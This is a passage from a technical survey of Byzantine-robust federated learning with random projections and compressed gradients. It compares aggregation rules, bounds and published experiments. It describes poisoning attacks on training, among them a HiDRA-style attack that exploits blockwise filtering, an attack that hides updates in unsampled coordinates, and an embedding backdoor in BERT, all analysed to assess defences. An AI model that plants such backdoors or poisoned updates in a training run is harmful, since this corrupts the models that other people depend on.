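Filling in this n × n table takes about n/2 multiplications per gradient entry, or 25 for 50 clients. Zuo and colleagues use a sparse S in which one entry in eight is nonzero. With 4,096 directions, each gradient entry then contributes to 512 projected values on average, so projecting takes about 20 times as many operations as computing the exact table.

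They give the running time of the projection as proportional to nd, which leaves out this factor of 512. In their tests, most versions of projected Krum took about 0.07 seconds whether S had 1,024 or 4,096 rows, so the arithmetic of projection doesn't seem to determine the time. Ordinary Krum took eight seconds, which suggests that the server computed the 1,225 distances one at a time instead of getting them all from a single matrix multiplication.

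The exact table also introduces no distortion and needs no secret directions. The n gradients span at most n dimensions, so n numbers per client can describe all their distances without error, whereas the condition for PDR always requires more than 18n. The weights of the geometric median depend only on the same table, so the server can repeat the median's averaging steps without using the full gradients again.

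Random projection takes less computation than the exact table when there are many clients and the server uses a structured S. Random sign flips with a fast transform take about log₂ d operations per gradient entry, or about 20 for a million parameters. With 1,000 clients, the exact table takes about 500 operations per entry.

### Projections computed by the clients

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to nearest-neighbour mixing. The server uses the projected vectors to find each client's nearest neighbours, then averages those neighbours' full vectors, which here are running averages of gradients. Finally, it combines the results with a robust rule.

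The clients compute the projections to save the server time. They generate S from common randomness and send both the full vector and its projection. The attackers therefore know S in advance, but they can attack without finding a vector that S maps to zero. A Byzantine client can send the projection of the honest average with an unrelated full vector. The server would then count this client among the nearest neighbours of most or all honest clients and mix its full vector into their averages. The robust rule is applied only after this mixing, so the vectors it receives are already corrupted. The server can prevent this by computing the projections itself with a secret S, but it then loses the time it meant to save.

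The published tests do not include this attack. Tao and colleagues compared projected with ordinary mixing under five attacks, using ten clients, two of them Byzantine, with very uneven data. On MNIST, the two methods' accuracies never differed by more than 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, they differed by at most 1.1 points, except under sign flipping with the geometric median, where the projected version did 2 to 3 points better. Tao and colleagues do not prove a robustness constant for projected mixing.

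They give the server's running time as n³ log n, independent of d, but this covers only the search for neighbours. Averaging the neighbours' full vectors for each of n clients still takes time proportional to n²d. A server could avoid that by following PDR more closely. It would run both the mixing and the robust rule on the projected vectors, compute each client's total weight, and then take one weighted average of the full vectors.

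### Scoring on random coordinates

Clients can also be scored without using distances. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) observe that an attack does damage only if the malicious gradients pull together in some direction, which increases the variance along it. Their method, Divide-and-Conquer, finds the direction in which the clients' gradients vary most, removes a fixed fraction of the clients, those furthest out along it, and averages the rest.

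Finding this direction among millions of coordinates is slow with standard methods, so the server first reduces the dimension by sampling coordinates at random. The server again uses the projection only for scoring, since it then removes some clients entirely and uses the full gradients of the rest.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the largest accuracy loss that any tested attack caused, including one designed against Divide-and-Conquer:

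| Task | Earlier robust rules | Divide-and-Conquer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 11.6 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 4.4 | 1.9 |

In these tests, all clients drew their data from the same distribution, which the theoretical guarantee also assumes. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters whose distribution differs between clients, the clear improvement was against attackers that did not know the honest gradients.

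Zuo and colleagues point out that when the server samples random coordinates, attackers can hide changes in the coordinates it does not sample. Keeping the sample secret does not prevent this. If the server samples 1% of a million coordinates, an attacker that changes one parameter escapes notice in 99% of rounds, however large the change, and an attacker that changes 100 parameters escapes in 37% of rounds. With a dense secret S, both changes would alter the projected values, because every parameter contributes to them.

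### Strong rules in blocks

Filtering, one of the strong rules, also finds the direction of greatest variance. It removes some outlying vectors, recomputes the direction and repeats these steps until the largest variance falls below a threshold. The repetition is needed because attackers can spread their vectors over several directions.

Earlier implementations made filtering and the similar no-regret rule usable in large models by dividing the coordinates into blocks of about 1,000 and running the rule on each block separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) presents HiDRA, an attack that exploits this division. A strong rule limits the bias in each block, but attackers can reach the limit in every block at once. The squared errors add up, so if the limits are equal, the total bias grows with the square root of the number of blocks. A model with 2¹⁸ (about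 260,000) parameters has 263 blocks, and the total bias can be about 16 times the bias in one block. With 2³⁰ parameters, the factor is about 1,000. When a strong rule is run in blocks, the bias therefore grows with √d again, which strong rules are supposed to prevent.

HiDRA also exploits the fixed threshold by placing the malicious vectors just below it. Lee and colleagues ran the attack on an MNIST model with 20% of clients corrupt. Accuracy fell to about 10% with either strong rule, the same as with a plain average.

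### RandEigen

RandEigen, the rule that Lee and colleagues propose, uses random projection to run filtering on all coordinates together:

1. The server projects all the gradients with a secret Gaussian matrix. It uses k = 100 ln d directions, about 1,250 for the MNIST model and 1,870 for BERT, a language model with about 2²⁷ parameters.
2. It finds the direction in which the short vectors vary most. To do this, it multiplies a random starting vector by their covariance matrix again and again, which turns it towards that direction.
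3. It measures how far each client lies from the mean along this direction. It removes each client with a probability proportional to that distance, so that the furthest client always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing. It also stops after 2b repetitions or when too few clients remain.
5. It averages the full gradients of the remaining clients.

The stopping rule replaces the fixed threshold, so the server does not need clean gradients to set a threshold, and an attacker using HiDRA has no known value to stay just below.

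A strong aggregation rule would lose most of its advantage if training used the projected values and honest noise were similar in all directions. RandEigen largely avoids this loss because its projection dimension k is much larger than the number of clients (100 for MNIST and 20 for BERT), so the projection roughly preserves the relations among all the gradients. Its final average also uses the full vectors.

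Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen with filtering in blocks when 20% of clients were corrupt. In the attacks on particular outputs, "success" is the share of targeted examples that the model classifies as the attacker wants. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Task | Measure | RandEigen | Filtering in blocks | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA | MNIST | accuracy | 93.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
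| HiDRA | SST-2 (BERT) | accuracy | 92.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Trimmed-mean attack | MNIST | accuracy | 94.1 | 94.1 | 14.7 |
| Model poisoning | MNIST | success | 10.0 | 30.0 | 100 |
| Embedding backdoor | SST-2 (BERT) | success | 6.6 | 9.1 | 100 |

The backdoor result is notable because the published tests of training on projected values did not include backdoors. RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round on MNIST, compared with 38 for filtering in blocks. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. It worked with up to a third of the clients corrupt. Beyond that, either accuracy dropped sharply or backdoors succeeded as often as with no defence.

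The results against HiDRA are less conclusive than they look because HiDRA targets rules with a fixed threshold, and RandEigen has none. An attack designed against RandEigen's own stopping rule would be a harder test, even if the attacker did not know the random directions.

The theory is also weaker than the phrase "independent of d" suggests. If a share ε of the vectors is corrupt, the proven bias is up to √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the most variable direction. This factor is 116 when one vector in twelve is corrupt, and it grows as ε shrinks. Projection may also put a given client's chance of removal off by more than 0.11. The theorem only guarantees that the probability of this is at most 48% for the MNIST model and 12% for BERT.

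The exact table of inner products would also help here. After centring, it gives the largest variance of the full gradients and each client's position along the direction of that variance. With 100 clients, computing the table takes about 50 multiplications per gradient entry, compared with 1,250 for RandEigen's projection. A server could therefore run filtering on all coordinates without blocks or random directions. RandEigen's projection needs fewer operations only when there are thousands of clients.

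### Projections among neighbouring gradients

The scores described so far can penalise honest clients with unusual data. Suppose honest gradients lie along a line from (−10, 0) to (10, 0), depending on each client's data, and an attacker sends (0, 3). The attacker's gradient is closer to the honest average than many honest gradients are, and it stands out only because it lies off the line.

*Robust Distributed Gradient Aggregation Using Projections onto Gradient Manifolds* (Kim, 2024) assumes that the gradients of clients with differing data lie near a manifold, a curved surface that looks flat up close. The method finds each gradient's nearest neighbours, takes the subspace they define, and accumulates random projections within it to measure how anomalous the gradient is. The random directions therefore come from a small subspace that depends on the data, whereas PDR draws them from the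 whole parameter space. Kim reports consistent improvements over existing robust rules when clients' data differ.

Secret random directions offer less protection in such a method, because the subspace comes from the gradients, which the standard attacker can see. Some defences look for anomalies relative to a subspace of honest gradients. *SpectralKrum* (2025) demonstrates that an attacker who knows this subspace can project its malicious update into it and escape detection. *SpectralKrum* estimates the subspace from past aggregates, which should be less contaminated than the current round's messages. But attackers can compute those aggregates too, from the models that the server sends out each round.

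## Communication cost and resilience

Methods that use random projection only to score clients do not shorten the messages. In CyBeR-0, FeedSign and Grad-BANT, each message has k numbers or fewer. The choice of k determines how much a client sends per round, how noisy each update is and how many rounds training takes. Its effect on resilience depends on whether all clients use the same directions.

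### Why clients need to share their directions

Suppose every honest client has the same gradient g, of length 1, and reports a hundredth of its coordinates, so d/k = 100. The server fills the missing entries with zeros and multiplies the reported ones by 100 to make the result unbiased. By the standard formula that Gupta and colleagues use, the average squared error of the resulting vector is (d/k − 1)‖g‖² = 99.

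When honest clients agree completely and all report the same coordinates, their lifted vectors are identical and the honest spread is 0. If each client instead draws its own coordinates, the spread is about 99, which can make malicious vectors hard to distinguish from honest ones. The table gives figures for 100 honest clients and a rule with κ = 0.1.

| | Separate coordinates | Shared coordinates |
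|---|---|---|
| Honest spread | 98 | 0 |
| Squared error that attackers can cause | 9.8 | 0 |
| Squared error of the honest average | 0.99 | 99 |

If clients choose separately which gradient coordinates to send, attackers can add an error three times as long as the gradient. Using the same coordinates for all clients prevents this, but makes the honest average much noisier because averaging cannot fill in entries that every client leaves out. This noise has a mean of zero, so it largely cancels over many rounds, whereas the attackers' error need not cancel because they can push in the same direction every round.

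When clients report different coordinates, a robust rule can also give the wrong update without any attack. Suppose ten clients each have the gradient (1, 1, …, 1) and each independently reports a random tenth of its entries, which the server multiplies by 10. The chance that at most one client reports a particular parameter is 74%. In that case, a trimmed mean that removes the largest and smallest values discards any nonzero value and outputs 0. Averaged over all parameters, the update is 44% of the correct size. If all clients report the same random tenth, the trimmed mean is 10 for those entries and 0 for the rest, which is correct on average.

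The messages are also longer, because clients that choose their own coordinates have to tell the server which ones they chose. Clients that choose their own dense directions have to identify those too. In ZO-FedSGD, the client's seed takes up half of each 64-bit message, by Cai and colleagues' count.

### RoSDHB

Gupta and colleagues build RoSDHB (Robust Sparsified Distributed Heavy-Ball) on shared random coordinates. A round has five steps:

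1. The server sends the model and a list of k random coordinates. A shared seed can replace the list.
2. Each honest client computes its full gradient and sends the k entries on the list. A Byzantine client sends any k numbers.
3. The server multiplies the values by d/k and puts zeros everywhere else, which gives a lifted vector g̃ᵢ for each client.
4. It updates a running average for each client, replacing mᵢ with βmᵢ + (1 − β)g̃ᵢ. This average is the client's momentum.
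5. It applies a robust rule to the n momentum vectors and subtracts γ times the result from θ.

Keeping the momentum at the server saves memory on the clients, which store only the model and the current gradient. Projecting onto single coordinates instead of dense directions also preserves the trimmed mean's protection of individual parameters.

RoSDHB shortens only the messages to the server. The momentum vectors contain entries from earlier rounds, so the aggregate can have d nonzero entries, and the server has to send the whole model. If clients send a tenth of their coordinates, each client's total traffic falls by 45%, from 2d numbers to 1.1d. In CyBeR-0, the messages in both directions have k numbers.

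The convergence theorem covers full gradients and clients whose honest spread is at most G² + B²‖∇F‖². It requires κB² ≤ 1/7, a learning rate γ of at most k/(23,200dL) and β = √(1 − 24γL). For a model picked at random from the T rounds, the average squared gradient is then at most

45(F(θ₀) − F*)/(γT(1 − κB²)) + 216κG²/(1 − κB²)

With the largest permitted γ, the first term is of order (d/k)/T. The second term, the error floor, is of order κG² and does not depend on k. Reporting fewer coordinates therefore slows training but does not worsen the model it eventually reaches. Gupta and colleagues point out that when B is above zero, the factor 1/(1 − κB²) makes compression and attackers amplify each other. Under the theorem's condition, this factor is at most 7/6, so the effect is small.

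The constants are too large for the theorem to describe a real training run. If B = 0 and d/k = 10, the first term is about 10 million times L(F(θ₀) − F*)/T. The squared gradient norm is at most 2L(F(θ₀) − F*) before training starts, so the bound gives no new information until about 5 million rounds. The required β would average over roughly 19,000 rounds, while the MNIST experiments lasted 250 rounds and used β = 0.8, which averages over about five.

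When clients compute full gradients, sharing the coordinates is enough to get this scaling without momentum. Shared random coordinates, scaled by √(d/k), are scaled orthonormal directions, so the earlier argument for CyBeR-0 applies to them too. For B = 0 and no momentum, it gives the bound 16(d/k) · L(F(θ₀) − F*)/T + 3κG². Momentum should help with the sampling noise of small batches, but the theorem does not cover that case.

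### Separate coordinates with corrections

Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which Rammal and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets every client choose its own coordinates and limits the resulting spread by having each client send corrections to a running estimate of its gradient. The client and the server both keep this estimate. In each round, the client sends k random entries of a correction that combines the change in the gradient since the last round with a small part of the estimate's remaining error. As training converges, the corrections shrink, and so does the noise from leaving out entries.

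Gupta and colleagues restate the guarantee of Byz-DASHA-PAGE for full gradients, in the case most favourable to it. Leaving out constants and the effect of B, the two bounds on the squared gradient are:

| Method | Term that vanishes with training | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| RoSDHB | (d/k)/T | κG² |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | (1 + 4(d/k − 1)(1/√n + √κ))/T | κG² |

The factor 1/√n + √κ is small when there are many clients and few attackers. Byz-DASHA-PAGE then needs fewer rounds, because the clients choose coordinates separately and their errors cancel out.

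Byz-DASHA-PAGE also has the smaller bound when all constants are included. With one attacker among 11 clients, a tenth of the coordinates and the trimmed mean's proven κ of 0.74, the term that shrinks with T is about 146 times L(F(θ₀) − F*)/T. For RoSDHB, the multiplier is 10 million in the published theorem and 160 in the argument without momentum. The gap between the published bounds probably comes from loose steps in RoSDHB's proof rather than a real difference in speed.

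Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs an extra assumption that limits how differently the clients' gradients can change as the model's parameters are updated. To show that this is a real restriction, Gupta and colleagues give two clients the losses ½Lx² + x⁴/12 and ½Lx² − x⁴/12. The gradient of the average loss changes at the constant rate L, but the difference between the clients' gradients changes at a rate that grows without limit. However, the honest spread in this example is x⁶/9, which also violates the assumption behind RoSDHB. A valid example would replace x⁴/12 with a function whose slope is sin(x²). The clients' gradients would then stay within a fixed distance of each other, while their rates of change would still differ without limit.

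### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods using ten honest clients, trimmed-mean aggregation, and attackers that searched for the most damaging attack strength. They tuned the learning rates without attackers. They trained a network with about 12,000 parameters on MNIST. The table shows the number of rounds needed to reach 85% accuracy under the Fall of Empires attack. The last two columns show how much data each RoSDHB client sent in total, measured in full gradients.

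| k/d | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, b = 1 | RoSDHB, b = 1 | Byz-DASHA-PAGE, b = 3 | RoSDHB, b = 3 | Total sent, b = 1 | Total sent, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 161 | 81 | 193 | 134 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 117 | 21 | 185 | 33 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 12 | 192 | 21 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 11 | 117 | 18 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 35 | 18 | 10.6 | 18.2 |

RoSDHB was faster in every case. Its clients sent the least data in total when they sent a tenth of the coordinates each round, about 80% less than without compression. Halving the number of coordinates from there roughly quadrupled the number of rounds, so the total went up.

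On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RoSDHB reached over 70% accuracy, compared with about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. RoSDHB also performed better when the data was split unevenly. In the most uneven split of MNIST, with one attacker and a tenth of the coordinates, it reached 93.7%, compared with 71.9% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

These results do not establish that RoSDHB is better because clients share coordinates. On MNIST it was 1.9 times as fast even when clients sent every coordinate, where sharing makes no difference. With between a tenth and half of the coordinates it was about 6 to 9 times as fast, which suggests that its way of handling compression helps. But with a twentieth of the coordinates it was only 1.4 to 2 times as fast, no better than without compression. The methods also use different kinds of momentum, and at k/d = 0.1 the tuned learning rate for RoSDHB was 20 times as large. A better test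 would run RoSDHB with separate coordinates for each client. If gradients changed slowly, momentum with β = 0.8 would reduce the spread of 99 in the opening example to about 11, which is still large enough for attackers to exploit.

### Whether fewer coordinates help attackers

Gupta and colleagues report that RoSDHB became more vulnerable when clients sent fewer coordinates, since adding attackers then caused a comparatively larger increase in the number of rounds. Their CIFAR-10 results support this. The table gives the number of rounds RoSDHB needed to reach 40% accuracy on that dataset.

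| k/d | One attacker | Three attackers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 87 | 3.4 times |
| 0.5 | 26 | 80 | 3.1 times |
| 0.75 | 28 | 68 | 2.4 times |

On MNIST, going from one to three attackers multiplied the number of rounds by 1.6 to 1.75 at every k, with no trend across k. The extra attackers added more rounds at small k only because training already took longer there.

The amplification on CIFAR-10 exceeded the theory's predicted maximum of 7/6. Clients in that experiment used small batches, which add sampling noise that the theorem does not cover. A client that reported a quarter of the coordinates still sent less in total than one that reported three quarters, by 57% with three attackers and 70% with one.

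The published tests show no sign that a small k weakens attackers. For strong rules, as calculated earlier, a small k can make attackers considerably stronger relative to the signal.

### Sending the largest entries

Some recent methods let clients choose deliberately which coordinates to send. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) introduces Byz-DM21, in which each client averages its gradients over time, averages the result again, and subtracts the server's current estimate. The client sends the k largest entries of this difference, along with their positions. The double averaging reduces sampling noise, and entries left out stay in the difference until they are large enough to send.

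With full gradients, the number of rounds that Byz-DM21 needs still grows as d/k in the worst case. When sampling noise dominates, the leading term in its bound does not contain k, so compression slows convergence only slightly if training continues for long enough. The error floor is of order κG², as for RoSDHB. In the comparison by Li, Liu and Yi, the floor of an earlier method, BROADCAST (2021), is of order (d/k)κG² with random coordinates, so reporting a hundredth of the coordinates makes it 100 times as high.

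### Rounds multiplied by k

Sending k numbers per round instead of d reduces total communication only if the number of rounds increases by a factor of less than d/k. If training on full gradients takes T₀ rounds, each client sends dT₀ numbers. In the worst case, training with k directions takes about (d/k)T₀ rounds, so each client still sends about dT₀ numbers.

Under the bound given earlier, training a model with a million parameters using 64 directions takes about 15,600 times as many rounds. For each full gradient it would otherwise send, a client sends 15,600 messages of 64 numbers, about a million numbers in total, which is as many as the full gradient contains. It also computes 15,600 gradients instead of one, or runs about two million forward passes if it uses zero-order estimates.

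Delays make this worse. If a client uploads at 10 megabits per second and every round adds a delay of 50 milliseconds, one full gradient of a million 32-bit numbers takes 3.2 seconds to upload, while the delays alone in 15,600 short rounds add up to 13 minutes.

RoSDHB did better than this worst case on MNIST. Reducing k from d to d/10 only doubled the number of rounds, so total communication fell to a fifth.

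### Effective rank

Fine-tuning large models can do far better because the loss has high curvature in only a few directions, and noise in the nearly flat directions barely affects it.

In the 2023 paper on MeZO, Malladi and colleagues expressed this through the effective rank r that also appears in FeedSign's bound, roughly the number of strongly curved directions. Cai and colleagues quote the resulting formula. Compared with full gradients, training on k random directions needs more rounds by a factor of

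(dr + d − 2)/(k(d + 2)) + 1

For a large model, this factor is about (r + 1)/k + 1. If the loss curves equally in all directions, r equals d and the factor becomes (d + k − 1)/k, which is the worst case again. Multiplying the factor by k gives how many numbers a client sends in place of one full gradient, about r + 1 + k. The next table compares the worst case with an illustrative effective rank of 100, for a model with 355 million parameters.

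| k | Slowdown, worst case | Numbers sent, worst case | Slowdown, r = 100 | Numbers sent, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 million | 355 million | 102 | 102 |
| 8 | 44 million | 355 million | 14 | 109 |
| 100 | 3.6 million | 355 million | 2 | 201 |
| 10,000 | 35,500 | 355 million | 1.01 | 10,101 |

When k is well below r, adding directions reduces the number of rounds and barely increases total communication. Once k is well above r, further directions hardly speed up training, and total communication grows in proportion to k.

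The formula assumes honest clients, but for k = 1 it should remain roughly right under attack. Attackers can change how far the model moves along the shared direction, within the limits of the robust rule, but can't replace that direction with a steeper one. With more directions, attackers can pick the steepest combination of them, which matters when k is comparable to r.

Cai and colleagues cite five studies, published between 2017 and 2020, that found the effective rank of well-trained networks to be small compared with d. Those studies predate the formula, which also requires the rank to stay small in a region around the current model. Cai and colleagues later used FeedSign, without attackers, to fine-tune OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The average score over eleven tasks was 53.3 before tuning, 66.1 with FeedSign and 72.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. These results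 indirectly support a small effective rank, because a slowdown by a factor of 13 billion would have made any visible improvement impossible.

Small models trained from scratch may benefit too. Egger and colleagues trained a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters on MNIST, without attackers, using different numbers of directions k. A single direction did much worse than full gradients, but 64 directions did nearly as well, even though the worst case would be a slowdown by a factor of 124. This evidence is weaker if both methods used the same learning rate, because full gradients might have trained faster with a larger one.

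### CyBeR-0 with a fixed total

Egger and colleagues also tested the trade-off between k and the number of rounds T. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with data distributed very unevenly across eight clients, two of which were Byzantine and used the Fall of Empires attack. In every run, kT was 20,000, so each client sent 20,000 numbers in total.

| k | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 86% |
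| 2 | 10,000 | 86% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,500 | 87% |

The standard deviation was 2 points in each case, so the differences could be due to chance. Egger and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds needed is almost inversely proportional to k. If so, k = 8 is a better choice than k = 1 on most networks, because the clients send as much data and evaluate the loss as often but wait for the server only an eighth as many times.

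Both columns of the previous table predict a roughly constant kT in this range, so comparing values of k reveals little about the effective rank. The total is more informative, because a single full gradient of this model has 355 million entries, almost 18,000 times as many numbers as a client sent during all of training.

Egger and colleagues list one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for all fine-tuning, which leaves some doubt about the trade-off. CyBeR-0 averages over the k directions, so at the same learning rate the expected movement per round does not depend on k. The run with k = 8 would then have made about an eighth of the total progress of the run with k = 1. Equal accuracies would mean that most of the 20,000 rounds were unnecessary on this easy task. Tests on SNLI or TREC, where attacks did more damage, would give a clearer answer.

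Local steps are another way to reduce the number of rounds. With k = 1 and 20,000 steps in total, accuracy was 86% when clients reported after every step or every five, and 81% when they reported after every ten. In the standard version of CyBeR-0, clients that take local steps send just as many numbers, but less often.

### How large the savings are

Egger and colleagues claim communication savings of two orders of magnitude on MNIST and up to seven for language models. The MNIST figure follows from the message length, since 7,850 divided by 64 is about 123 and all runs had 400 rounds.

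For RoBERTa-large, a client sends 355 million times as many numbers per round with ordinary fine-tuning as with CyBeR-0, but CyBeR-0 needs more rounds. If ordinary fine-tuning took 1,000 rounds, a client would send 355 billion numbers in total, about 18 million times the 20,000 it sends with CyBeR-0. This agrees with the claimed saving of seven orders of magnitude. The saving would be smaller compared with LoRA, whose clients send updates only for the small matrices they train.

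FeedSign's one-bit votes save even more communication. They also serve as a compact copy of the fine-tuned model, because anyone with the original model and the seeds can rebuild it from them. Cai and colleagues say that 10,000 steps take less than 200 bytes, but at one bit per step they take 1,250 bytes, which is still far smaller than the 24 GB of OPT-13B.

Communication is reduced much less for image models trained from scratch. With Grad-BANT, going from half to a tenth of the coordinates cut the total data sent by a factor of four.

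### Paying for privacy

Protections that are far too demanding for full gradients could be practical for short messages. Egger and Bitar test this with a protocol that hides clients' messages from the server while still applying a robust rule.

Each client splits its message into random-looking pieces, one for every client. Small groups of clients learn nothing from their pieces, but the clients can use them to calculate the distances between all messages. From this calculation, the server receives only the distances, which it uses to find every client's nearest neighbours. It then retrieves the sum of the messages in each group of neighbours, in a disguised form. The clients and the server repeat the distance calculation on these sums so that the server can apply Krum or Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected vectors. The protocol works if n is greater than both 3b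 and 2(z + b), where z is the number of clients that may pool their information.

Each client's communication per round grows as dn² + n². Leaving out constant factors, that is about 80 billion numbers for RoBERTa-large and 15 clients, or about 1,350 if each client replaces its gradient with five projected values. Egger and Bitar give the saving per round as a factor of 71 million, which is the model's 355 million parameters divided by 5. Including the n² term reduces the factor to about 59 million. Projection needs less communication however many rounds training with full gradients would take, because all 20,000 rounds of their fine-tuning take about 27 million numbers per client, 3,000 times less than one private round with full gradients.

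In that run, three of the 15 clients used the A Little Is Enough attack on SST-2. The private methods reached about the same accuracy as a trimmed mean without privacy. This is a mild test, since the attack did little damage to CyBeR-0 on this task in the earlier experiments.

Privacy may cost robustness under stronger attacks. The protocol needs a rule based on distances, which excludes the trimmed mean. On MNIST, Egger and Bitar used 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine. Under Fall of Empires, the most damaging attack, these were the accuracies in per cent:

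| Rule | Projected values | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 36.9 | 23.5 |
| Krum with mixing | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Multi-Krum with mixing | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The trimmed mean on projected values had a worst case of 69.9% in CyBeR-0's very similar test, about 15 points higher than that of the best private method that uses projected values.

Small k also weakens privacy, because the distances the server learns reveal more about short messages. With k = 1, the distances determine all the clients' numbers except for a common shift and a possible reversal of their order. The server also knows the final aggregate and which clients' messages went into it, so it can work out the shift and narrow the hidden numbers down to two possibilities. With k = 5 and 15 clients, there are 75 hidden numbers, and the server can determine them all except for an unknown rotation, which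 takes only 10 numbers to describe. For full gradients, the same distances reveal almost nothing about the individual entries.
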